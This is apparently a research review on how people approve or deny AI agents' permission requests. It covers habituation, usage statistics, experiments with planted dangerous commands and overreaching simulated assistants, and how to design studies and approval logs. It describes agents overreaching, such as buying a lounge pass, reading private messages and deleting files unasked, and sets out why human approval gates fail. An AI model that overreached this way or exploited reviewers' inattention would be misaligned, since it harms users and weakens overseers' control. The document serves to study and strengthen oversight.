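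The foreign decisions are an imperfect measure of correctness because those offices also make mistakes and their laws differ. The results also don't include a full catch rate or a false-denial rate, so they cannot show how much of the change came from lower sensitivity. Still, the study combines a large change in time per case with some evidence about decision quality, which the parole and helpline studies lack.

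Supervisors assign applications at random, so the share that deserve refusal should also stay about the same after a promotion. A change in that share is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, the size of the effect may be different for approval requests, because an examiner works on a case for hours and a developer often decides in seconds.

### Reading scans and warrants quickly

A second reading or a later diagnosis can reveal what a radiologist missed. In a small pilot experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), radiologists missed more major findings when they read CT scans about twice as fast as they normally did. Hanna and colleagues (2018) analysed records of 2.9 million examinations and found that major errors were associated with longer and busier shifts.

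Both studies measured mistakes as well as speed. The experiment controlled how fast people worked, so it is better evidence that haste causes misses, but it included very few radiologists. The records cover ordinary work on a much larger scale. But busy shifts may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how ill the patients are, and the records leave out errors that nobody later noticed.

Research on search warrants has mostly had to rely on how quickly judges decide. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used records from an electronic system in Utah to measure how long judges spent reviewing police applications. Judges approved nearly all of them, often within a few minutes.

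An application for an electronic warrant is much like an approval request, because the police must wait until a judge allows or refuses the search. Time stamps can show that a judge decided on a long application too quickly to have read it in full. But a fast approval may be correct, especially if the application is short or a prosecutor has already checked it. To find out how many approvals were mistakes, other judges would have to review a sample of the applications without knowing the original decisions. Speed alone also doesn't show whether judges would read more carefully if they received fewer applications.

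### A limit on the number of slides

US law limits how many cervical smears a cytotechnologist may examine. These laboratory workers search each smear under a microscope for abnormal cells, which may be very rare among thousands of normal ones. In 1987, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked cytotechnologists at some laboratories were missing cancers. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which required a national limit on cytotechnologists' workload.

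Federal regulations limit each person to 100 slides in any 24 hours, including slides examined at other laboratories. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes per slide on average. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine no more than 50. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a target.

An individual screener's limit can be lower. A supervisor must set it based on the screener's performance and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the smears that screeners judged normal, which can reveal abnormalities they missed.

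Later evidence supports having a limit more clearly than it supports setting it at 100 slides a day. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) studied screeners using an automated microscope that selects areas of each slide for them to examine. Accuracy fell significantly when their workload rose above 100 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended average workloads well below 100 with such systems. These findings suggest that the legal maximum is too high for at least some kinds of screening, but they don't identify a sharp threshold between safe and unsafe workloads. The right limit probably depends on the equipment, the person and how difficult the slides are.

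Under a workload limit of this kind, a person still reads every smear, but a laboratory with too many smears has to hire more staff or let patients wait. Likewise, if a company limited each developer to 100 approvals a day, somebody else would have to answer the next request, or the agent would have to stop until the following day. Raising the approval threshold, the level of risk above which a person has to decide, would instead leave some cases without a human decision.

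The limit on slides gives screeners more time for each one, but a screener who examines 50 instead of 100 still sees the same small share of abnormal smears, and may miss them because they are rare.

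## What has been found when people approve the actions of AI agents?

Most of the direct evidence on how people handle approval requests from AI agents dates from 2026. It includes usage figures from Anthropic, a survey of software practitioners, and a few experiments in which people supervised an agent or checked its work.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first reported the rate, and 97% when Anthropic updated it in August 2026. Users therefore answered about 14 prompts for every one they denied at the first rate, and about 33 at the second. These rates don't measure whether the decisions were right.

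The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which is a much higher rate. But a user may reject a plan to ask for a different one, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of decision. The difference therefore may not mean that people pay more attention to requests that come less often and matter more.

Many people also arrange to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. People who find the requests tiresome can therefore drop out of the approval statistics, and those who remain may be more patient than average.

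Experienced users rely more on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of that study, use of full automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. The rate of interruptions, where the user stops the agent in the middle of its work, also rose, from 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

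Anthropic's explanation, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is that trust builds gradually, though some users may just be adjusting the settings to their taste. Weariness with prompts would produce the same pattern. The experienced users were also unusually active, starting about five sessions a day to reach 750 within five months of signing up, and may have differed from the others from the beginning. The rise in interruptions could mean that people moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. But an interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether people stopped the right actions.

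*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly on the software platform GitHub. In 80 of them (28%), automatic approval contributed to the problem. In 31, the user got a prompt that gave too little information to judge the action. The paper argues that people turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

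That is plausible, but the reports can't show how many requests a user had answered before turning prompts off. They also don't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely, which would require knowing how often people use it without any damage. A quarter of Claude Code sessions run without prompts. If the same is true of other products, about a quarter of the reports would involve sessions without prompts even if prompts prevented nothing, which is close to the actual 28%. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover 13 products and 83 of the reports describe a flaw that had not yet harmed anyone.

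### What developers say about their own approvals

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could pick more than one answer, so some probably handle requests differently at different times.

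A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. In the interviews, some people blamed the number of requests. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

However, most respondents said they did not treat all requests alike. They said they checked a request more carefully if the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) or if the request was unexpected (63.6%). About three in ten said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Similarly, the emergency physicians overrode fewer alerts for their sickest patients. If the survey answers are accurate, developers could pay much less attention on average and still catch almost as large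 a share of the most dangerous requests.

People are not reliable judges of their own vigilance, though, and the survey answers could not be checked against real decisions. The participants also came from the researchers' own contacts and online forums, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Finding out whether people deny the right requests requires testing them on requests whose right answers are known.

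### An experiment with three ways of asking

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults who did not work in software each supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were "overreach", meaning nobody had asked for them. For example, it tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read private messages, and permanently delete an old timesheet.

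Participants used one of three designs. In the every-action group, they allowed or denied all 18 actions. In the model-filtered group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight necessary ones through and leaving the other ten, including all the overreach, for the participant to decide. In the rule-writing group, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The assistant then followed those rules, and five necessary actions that fitted no category ran automatically.

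The table combines figures that Yan reports with some calculated from them.

| | Every action | Model-filtered | Rule-writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Average time per request | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Overreach approved, of that shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
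| Overreach that went ahead, of all attempted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who received fewer requests did not make better decisions about them. The model-filtered group received just over half as many requests as the every-action group and spent longer on each, yet approved slightly more of the overreach. They should also have had more reason to be suspicious, because 70% of the actions they saw were overreach.

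The gap between these two groups is too small to support the opposite conclusion, that fewer requests make people's approvals worse. Yan reports comparisons between the rule-writing group and each of the other groups, but none among the other groups themselves. A rough calculation from the counts gives a difference of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 14 points. The true interval is wider because each person made seven of the decisions.

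Yan's study could also easily have missed a small benefit from fewer requests. In the app-store experiment described earlier, each warning that students had already seen cut the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7%. In Yan's study, each request followed an average of 8.5 earlier ones in the every-action group and 4.5 in the model-filtered group. If people habituated at the same rate, those four extra requests would lower a 60% catch rate by only two or three percentage points, which is too small a difference for an experiment of this size to detect.

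The every-action group wrongly denied about 6% of the necessary actions, and the model-filtered group wrongly denied about 11% of the three that it saw. Combined with the catch rates, these rough false-denial rates give a d′ of about 1.8 for the every-action group and 1.3 for the model-filtered group. But the model-filtered group saw only the necessary actions that the model had classified as doubtful, which were probably harder to judge, so its lower d′ doesn't mean that its participants were less perceptive.

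The rule-writing group differed much more from the others. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the every-action group (95% interval: 8 to 32). It also blocked about 15 points less than the model-filtered group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rule-writing and model-filtered groups received almost the same number of requests, so the number of requests can't explain the gap between them.

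The study's design inflates the 66.8% slightly, because participants saw an action only if their own rule for that category was "ask". Someone who had chosen "never" for private information, for example, had no chance to deny those requests. Of all the overreach that the assistant attempted in this group, including what the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60.4% still went ahead.

Yan also recruited 19 more people for the rule-writing group alone, after assigning the original participants to the three designs at random. Without these 19, the rule-writing group's shortfall against the every-action group grew to 25 points, but only 16 rule-writers remained.

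Writing the rules may therefore have made people more willing to approve requests. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and perhaps they then felt that the rules, or the requests themselves, were already protecting them. The experiment was not set up to test these explanations, and it compared whole designs that differed in many ways.

Some of the overreach may also have been reasonable. In the every-action group, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which a careful person might well allow. Leaving that action out lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but doesn't change their order. A fairer test compares people's approvals with what they had said before the task about how an assistant should treat some of the same actions. People in the rule-writing group received 56 requests for overreaching actions that they had said an assistant should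 never take, and they approved 24.

Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so asking only about that would not have revealed the difference in which actions they allowed.

The study provides little evidence about long or busy sessions. It took about 11 minutes on average, including the questionnaires, and put no real money or private data at risk. In every group, at least 39% of the requests were overreach, whereas a developer who accepts 97% of an agent's requests is probably seeing far fewer bad ones.

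### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic ran a much larger test in which bad requests were rare. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, so in the oversight literature it would count as a planted test request.

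Only 143 testers denied the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Of the studies of AI agents described here, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of the number of requests, and the catch rate was lower after more prompts, as habituation would predict.

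Anthropic's result leaves the cause of the difference between the early and late groups uncertain. Anthropic does not say that it assigned the number of earlier prompts at random. If it did not, testers who clicked through prompts without reading them may have reached 50 sooner than careful ones, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. Testers who had answered more prompts had probably also worked longer, so tiredness could have contributed. Every prompt before the dangerous one had been harmless, which gave testers more and more reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

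Anthropic also did not publish a false-denial rate, so the drop could reflect either a loss of sensitivity or a higher criterion. Suppose testers wrongly denied 3% of ordinary prompts early in a session. If they still denied 3% after 50 prompts, their d′ had fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2, and they could barely tell the dangerous command from the rest. If they instead denied only 0.5% by then, their d′ had not changed, and they had only become more reluctant to deny prompts.

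Even early in a session, before they had answered many prompts, 83% of testers approved the dangerous command. Repetition therefore can't explain most of the failures.

The setting probably made the early rate worse than it would be at work. The testers were not risking a codebase of their own, and they thought their job was to write code. In the browser game described by scalex.dev, players whose only task was to spot threats caught about two-thirds of them. The difference suggests that what people think their task is strongly affects how many threats they catch, though the commands also differed. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made its automatic approver the default.

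### Errors that people miss when there is little to check

People can also miss an agent's mistakes when they have only a few things to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the program, and the participant decided when it was good enough to hand over. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed an automatic check in another third, which made the problem obvious, and in the rest contained a silent defect that the automatic checks did not detect.

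Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over defective code, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had enough time and did not face a stream of requests. Those who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory automatic check. In 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent whether its code was right. In 40 cases, participants tested something relevant to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They found the other two defects in other ways, for instance by reading the code.

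In one task, a reasonable check could easily have missed the agent's mistake. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who tested a cancelled charge would have seen a correct result. Only a test with a refund, or a careful reading of the code, would have exposed the mistake. A person in that position needs help working out what to test more than they need fewer requests.

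Participants improved during the session, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions did. In the second half, more of them recognised the defect when their checks exposed it, though they did not check more often. With so few tasks, practice and feedback apparently outweighed any tiredness.

A visible failure may also have made participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. That would fit the research on rare targets, in which people adjust to what they have recently seen. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

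*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with an agent that uses a web browser. It reports three studies of 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology company had the agent do three errands at the same time: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect tuna recipes from a website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The software showed every step the agent took and asked for approval before any irreversible action.

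The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

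Approval requests would not have caught most of these mistakes. Estimating a price or reading the wrong website is not irreversible, so neither would have triggered a request. The errors were in the reasoning between actions, and each action looked harmless.

The second study asked people to judge answers that the agent had already produced, two-thirds of them wrong. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants identified 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65%. The two designs also came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a sensible process.

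The third study combined the best features in a new display. People found errors faster with it, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

In both sets of experiments, people checked finished work instead of approving actions in advance, and errors were much more common than bad requests are likely to be in ordinary use. People missed many of the errors, which were hard to see with the evidence they had or thought to look for. Neither a heavy load nor a low expectation of trouble explains these misses. Asking for approval less often would help people catch such errors only if they used the extra time to look in the right place.

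### When agents multiply the code to review

Researchers can observe rising workloads in real jobs at software companies. Before a programmer's change becomes part of a shared program, a colleague usually reviews it as a "pull request". A pull request is a kind of approval request, though it covers a finished piece of work and may take much longer to judge than a single command.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company before and after it introduced a "2x" mandate for work with AI. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

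The figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human review still grew by roughly 40% per developer. The paper concludes that the company kept up by letting other changes skip human review, not by having people review faster. People showed no sign of rushing when they reviewed code written by AI. Those pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

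The share of pull requests that developers accepted hardly changed. The paper notes that this share is a poor measure of quality once reviews become more lenient or automatic. The approval rate for an agent's commands has the same weakness.

Reverts look more promising. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier one caused a problem. They rose 1.4-fold per developer, less than the 1.8-fold rise in pull requests, so the company undid a slightly smaller share of its changes than before. It would be a mistake to conclude that reviewers were doing as well as ever. If developers reverted changes only because of faults, the revert rate would be

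revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of those that reviewers miss × share of the missed ones that somebody later reverts.

The number of reverted changes can stay the same even when reviewers catch fewer faults. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 10 get through, and if developers later revert half of those, there are 5 reverts. If reviewers catch only 60%, 20 get through, but if developers revert a quarter of those, there are again 5 reverts. The second case is quite likely when the amount of code grows quickly, because people have less time to trace a fault to the change that caused it. They may also repair the fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, or not discover it until after the study has ended. A better coding agent would also lower the revert rate, even if the reviewers did not change.

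*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces throughout the period. The share they reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

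That gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit many changes. Work may escape review because one author submits so much of it, whether or not an AI wrote it.

The number of human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which the paper interprets as a possible sign that reviewers were paying less attention. That may be right, but the decline could also occur because agents tend to submit larger changes (a median of 66 lines compared with 41 at the company with the mandate). A reviewer who makes the same two comments on a longer change makes fewer comments per line, even if they read it just as carefully.

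## How could an experiment isolate the effect of approval frequency?

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of AI agents' code and found that their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. The reviewers may have become careless, but the agents may also have improved. An experimenter could separate these explanations if they randomly assigned how many requests each person received and knew which requests were bad.

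### Fixed number or fixed share

An experiment cannot vary how often reviewers get requests while keeping both the number and the share of bad requests constant. If one group gets 10 requests an hour and another gets 40, the experimenter has to decide how many of the additional 30 should be bad. If none are, both groups see the same number of bad requests, but the share is only a quarter as high in the busier group. If the share stays the same, the busier group sees four times as many bad requests and gets more practice at spotting them.

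A fixed-number design keeps the number of bad requests the same as the total number of requests changes. It shows what happens when a team lowers its threshold for requiring approval, because nearly all the requests this adds are harmless. A drop in the catch rate could come from the extra work or from the lower share of bad requests, but the team would get both and needs to know their combined effect. A fixed-share design keeps the share of bad requests the same, so it is better for finding out whether frequency itself does harm.

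In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) ran a fixed-number experiment with security alerts. They divided 124 students into 63 teams, which searched a university's recorded network traffic for attacks. Every team faced the same two simulated attacks. Some teams used the software's default alert rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules. The disabled rules flagged things the university had no reason to monitor, such as chat programs.

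Among student teams that received fewer irrelevant alerts, 71% reported at least one attack, compared with 57% under the default rules. Teams with fewer irrelevant alerts had about three times the odds of reporting an attack that raised only one high-priority alert. There was no reliable difference for the other attack, which raised several. The students could choose which alerts to open, so the result may not apply to approval requests.

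### Crossing frequency with the share of bad requests

A factorial experiment varies two things at once and tests every combination. Researchers could randomly assign each person to one of three approval frequencies and one of three shares of bad requests. The table shows how many bad requests a person would see in five days of seven hours each.

| Requests per hour | Requests in the week | 2% bad | 4% bad | 8% bad |
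|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 20 | 700 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| 40 | 1,400 | 28 | 56 | 112 |

Each column is a fixed-share experiment. The three groups on the diagonal, each with 28 bad requests, form a fixed-number experiment. Each row shows the effect of changing the share while the workload stays the same. If people catch fewer bad requests along the diagonal but not down the columns, the lower share caused the drop, not the extra work.

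Loeb and Binford (1968), in *Variation in performance on auditory and visual monitoring tasks*, used a similar grid to study how people monitor for rare signals. In their listening task, people sometimes detected fewer signals when events came faster, even when the same share of events were signals. An experimenter therefore can't assume that only the share matters.

Each person should be tested at only one share, because caution learned under one condition can carry over to the next, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiment with shapes. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) tested a separate group at each of five shares in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*.

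The experimenter should also record each request's position in the session and spread the bad requests randomly over the week, with the same number each day where possible. Position alone doesn't separate the effect of having handled many requests from the effect of having worked for many hours. A person who gets 40 requests an hour reaches the hundredth after two and a half hours, while a person who gets 10 an hour reaches it on the second day.

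To separate the effect of the current pace from that of the requests already answered, the experimenter could move a random half of the busiest group from 40 requests an hour to 10 on the fourth morning. If their catch rate recovers compared with those who stay at 40, the current pace matters. If both halves' catch rates remain equally low, the number of requests they have already answered is a more likely cause.

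### The work, the stakes and the right answers

Participants need a main job, such as repairing small programs, while an agent works in another window and stops to request their approval. Without competing work, they might review requests much more carefully than a busy developer would.

The approval prompt must give participants enough evidence to judge a request. If they miss most bad requests even when rested, the catch rate has little room to fall. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers answered 12 requests each, half of them bad, using one of four prompt designs. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the bad requests and took a median of 16 seconds per request. When they also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, they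 approved 32.5% of the bad requests and took a median of 39 seconds.

At 39 seconds each, 40 requests an hour take up 26 minutes. Frequent requests therefore also put people under time pressure, which is part of the effect an employer would see. To measure how much time pressure contributes, the experimenter could randomly choose half of the participants and pause the clock on their main job during each request.

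Several experts should label the requests independently before the experiment, with full knowledge of what each action would do. They may disagree often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three AI personas standing in for human reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, many deliberately difficult. Their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Leaving out disputed requests makes the scoring fairer but makes the test easier than real work.

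A week of testing needs many labelled requests, because participants would recognise repeats. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an open platform and a set of 73 labelled security alarms for this kind of research, but the busiest group in the table would need 1,400 different requests per person.

Participants must also know the stakes, because those in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked AI output less when little depended on it or they were short of time. The experimenter could deduct $1 from a participant's bonus for each bad request they approve and 5 cents for each acceptable one they deny, and should use the same amounts in every group. These amounts determine the best criterion for each share of bad requests, so the experimenter can check whether people who became more reluctant to deny requests were making a mistake or responding sensibly to a lower share.

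### What to record

The main outcomes are the catch rate and the false-denial rate. Some studies also report precision, the share of a reviewer's denials that are correct, but precision changes with the share of bad requests even when the other two rates stay the same.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) shows the problem. Its analysis covers 51 volunteers who each decided which of 50 login alarms to pass to a senior analyst. In one group, 25 of the alarms were real, and in the other, seven were. Median precision was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second. The paper treats this as evidence that people judged worse when more alarms were false.

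A reviewer who passes on 78% of real alarms and 28% of false ones would have a precision of 74% in the first group and 31% in the second, without any change in judgement. The paper's averages imply that people passed on about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and 23% in the second, so they made more of these mistakes in the second group only because they saw more false alarms.

Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (*c*) are harder to estimate for each person. Someone who sees seven bad requests may catch all of them or none, which makes the usual correction necessary. Loeb and Binford suspected that such corrections had inflated some of their criterion estimates for ten-minute blocks. It is safer to fit one model to all the decisions:

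probability of denial = Φ(d′ × *x* − *c*)

Here *x* is +½ for a bad request and −½ for an acceptable one, and Φ, the inverse of the function z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The model can let d′ and *c* vary with the approval frequency, the share of bad requests and the position in the session. It should also account for differences between people and between requests. Hossain and colleagues made similar adjustments because treating their 960 decisions as independent would have made their results look more precise than they were.

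Decision time can show whether people stopped reading long requests, but the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed that neither speed nor confidence can replace the catch rate.

A memory test can help explain why participants approve bad requests. *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement* tested whether people could recall or recognise the signals they had failed to report. An approval experiment could end each day by showing participants some of their most recent requests, mixed with others that never appeared, and asking which ones they had approved. A participant who recognises a bad request they approved probably read it and misjudged it, while one who doesn't may never have read it. Every group should be tested on the same number of recent requests, because people who answered 280 in a day will forget more of them than people who answered 70.

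### How many people the experiment needs

Say the less busy group catches 60% of bad requests, and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 50% in the busier one. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent bad requests needed in each group is then

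n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p is their average. With 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55, the answer is about 387.

However, one person's decisions are not independent, because careful people tend to catch more bad requests than careless ones. If each person sees *m* bad requests and any two of that person's decisions about them have a correlation of *r*, the experimenter must multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With seven bad requests per person and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.2. The experimenter needs about 852 bad requests, or 122 people, in each group. If 2% of requests are bad, each person has to answer 350 requests.

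The assumed correlation of 0.2 is reasonable. In the experiment with login alarms, the spread of catch rates between people implies a correlation of about 0.17 or 0.18 in both groups.

Giving each participant more bad requests does little to reduce the number of participants needed. With 28 bad requests per person instead of seven, each group would still need 89 people. Even with an unlimited number, each group would need about 78, because more decisions from the same people provide little information about how other people would behave.

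Small experiments can easily miss important effects. In the login-alarm experiment, people caught an average of 78% of real alarms when half of the alarms were real and 69% when few were. The difference was not statistically significant, but its rough 95% interval runs from a 3-point improvement to a 21-point decline, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a serious decline.

The full grid would take many people and a lot of time. Comparing the three frequencies with 122 people at each takes 366 people and nearly 13,000 hours of work. Testing whether frequency does more harm at one share than at another takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested only one alternative to its own method for timing confirmations and simulated the others, partly because testing more policies would have multiplied the conditions.

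A team that only wants to know whether to lower its threshold could run just the two extreme groups on the diagonal, with 89 people in each. The additional requests should then be the low-risk actions that a lower threshold would add. But in the full grid, acceptable requests should be of the same kind in every group, because easier requests in some groups could hide the effect of frequency.

### Fitting a curve of catch rate against load

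Three frequencies can show whether the catch rate falls, but they are too few to test its shape, because a parabola passes exactly through any three points. The experimenter could add groups at 5 and 80 requests an hour, perhaps only at the 8% share, and fit the curve

ln[p / (1 − p)] = *a* + *kx* + *qx*²

where p is the catch rate and *x* counts doublings from 20 requests an hour. Five an hour is −2, 20 is 0 and 80 is +2. If frequency makes no difference, *k* and *q* are both zero and the line is flat. A steady decline has a negative *k* and a *q* of zero. An inverted U has a negative *q* and a peak at *x* = −*k*/(2*q*), somewhere between the lowest and highest loads.

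To test the curve against a flat line, the experimenter checks whether *k* and *q* together improve the fit by more than chance would. To support an inverted U, the data must also show that the catch rate rises as the load increases from its lowest level and falls as the load approaches its highest. A negative *q* is not enough, because *q* will also be negative if the catch rate stays level up to 20 requests an hour and then drops.

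Failing to find a difference does not prove that approval frequency has no effect. The experimenter should decide beforehand what size of change would be too small to matter, as Yan noted when declining to call three permission designs equivalent. If a five-point drop would matter, even detecting it requires about 482 people per group, with each person reviewing seven bad requests.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes a different kind of curve. Its simulated reviewer has a catch rate of 100% up to a certain number of requests, after which the rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. If the decline starts after 25 requests, it ends at request 65. The paper calls for a study of real reviewers to replace this assumption. Such a study would also have to estimate the starting catch rate, since even rested people make mistakes, and plot the catch rate against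 the number of requests answered so far, not the number per hour.

The paper also reports an inverted U, but for the safety of the whole system. In the simulation, asking about too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, and asking about too many wears out the reviewer. Safety can therefore peak at a moderate number of requests even though the reviewer's catch rate never rises with load. An experiment that found no inverted U in the catch rate would not contradict the simulation's result.

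A week is also too short to test whether people who are rarely asked lose their skills. That would take months, with some participants receiving only a few requests a week.

### Volunteers, suspicion and learning

Paid volunteers may care more about finishing quickly than an employee who would have to repair the damage from a bad approval. Researchers often exclude participants who fail attention checks. The login-alarm experiment included two alarms whose text told people which answer to choose, and the researchers discarded the data of one person who got one wrong. An experiment on approval frequency that excluded people for failing a late check would remove the lapses of attention it is meant to measure. The checks should come during training, before the random assignment. People may also be more likely to drop out of the groups that get more requests, so the experimenter should report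 how many left each group and whether they had been missing more bad requests than those who stayed.

Participants who suspect a test may check more carefully than they would at work. Rosso and colleagues told students to expect at least one attack, and acknowledge that this gave the students a reason to look for something. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls missed planted errors direct evidence of degraded judgement. But a missed error shows degraded judgement only if the same person, or a comparable group, catches similar errors when there are fewer requests to review.

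Suspicion is a particular problem for the fixed-share design, because people in busier groups see more bad requests and have more chances to realise that somebody planted them. Planted requests should therefore look like mistakes the agent could plausibly make. The experimenter can also compare responses to only the first bad request each person sees, placing it at the same point in the week for everyone. The experimenter should not exclude participants who later say they suspected a test, since the number of requests may have caused their suspicion.

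Learning during an experiment can hide a decline in approval quality. In the login-alarm experiment, people decided faster as the session went on, and the researchers could not tell whether participants had learned what to look for or grown tired. A practice day with feedback would let participants do most of their learning before the measurements begin.

Another group could help separate general tiredness from the effects of past requests. Its members would do the main job all week but get no requests until the last day, when they would answer 40 an hour. If they caught more bad requests that day than people who had been answering 40 an hour since Monday, tiredness from the main job could not explain the difference.

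## How could the effect be measured in records of real approvals?

An experiment on approvals lasts days or weeks, and its participants know they are taking part. A company's approval log can cover many months of decisions by people who have to deal with the results. But no experimenter assigned the requests, so a reviewer's busy days may differ from quiet ones in ways other than the number of requests.

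### What the log must hold

A log that holds only commands and decisions yields an approval rate and little else. The table lists what an analyst would need.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| When the request appeared and when the person answered | Gives the decision time |
| Everything the prompt displayed | Shows whether the person could have recognised a bad request |
| Estimated risk, fixed before the decision | Allows comparisons between similar requests |
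| The decision and its scope | Separates a single approval from one for a session or a batch |
| Edits to the proposed action | Reveals corrections that would otherwise count as plain approvals |
| Recent load | Gives the number of requests that arrived in the past hour and since the start of the day |
| Later outcome, with its date | Identifies approved actions that did harm |

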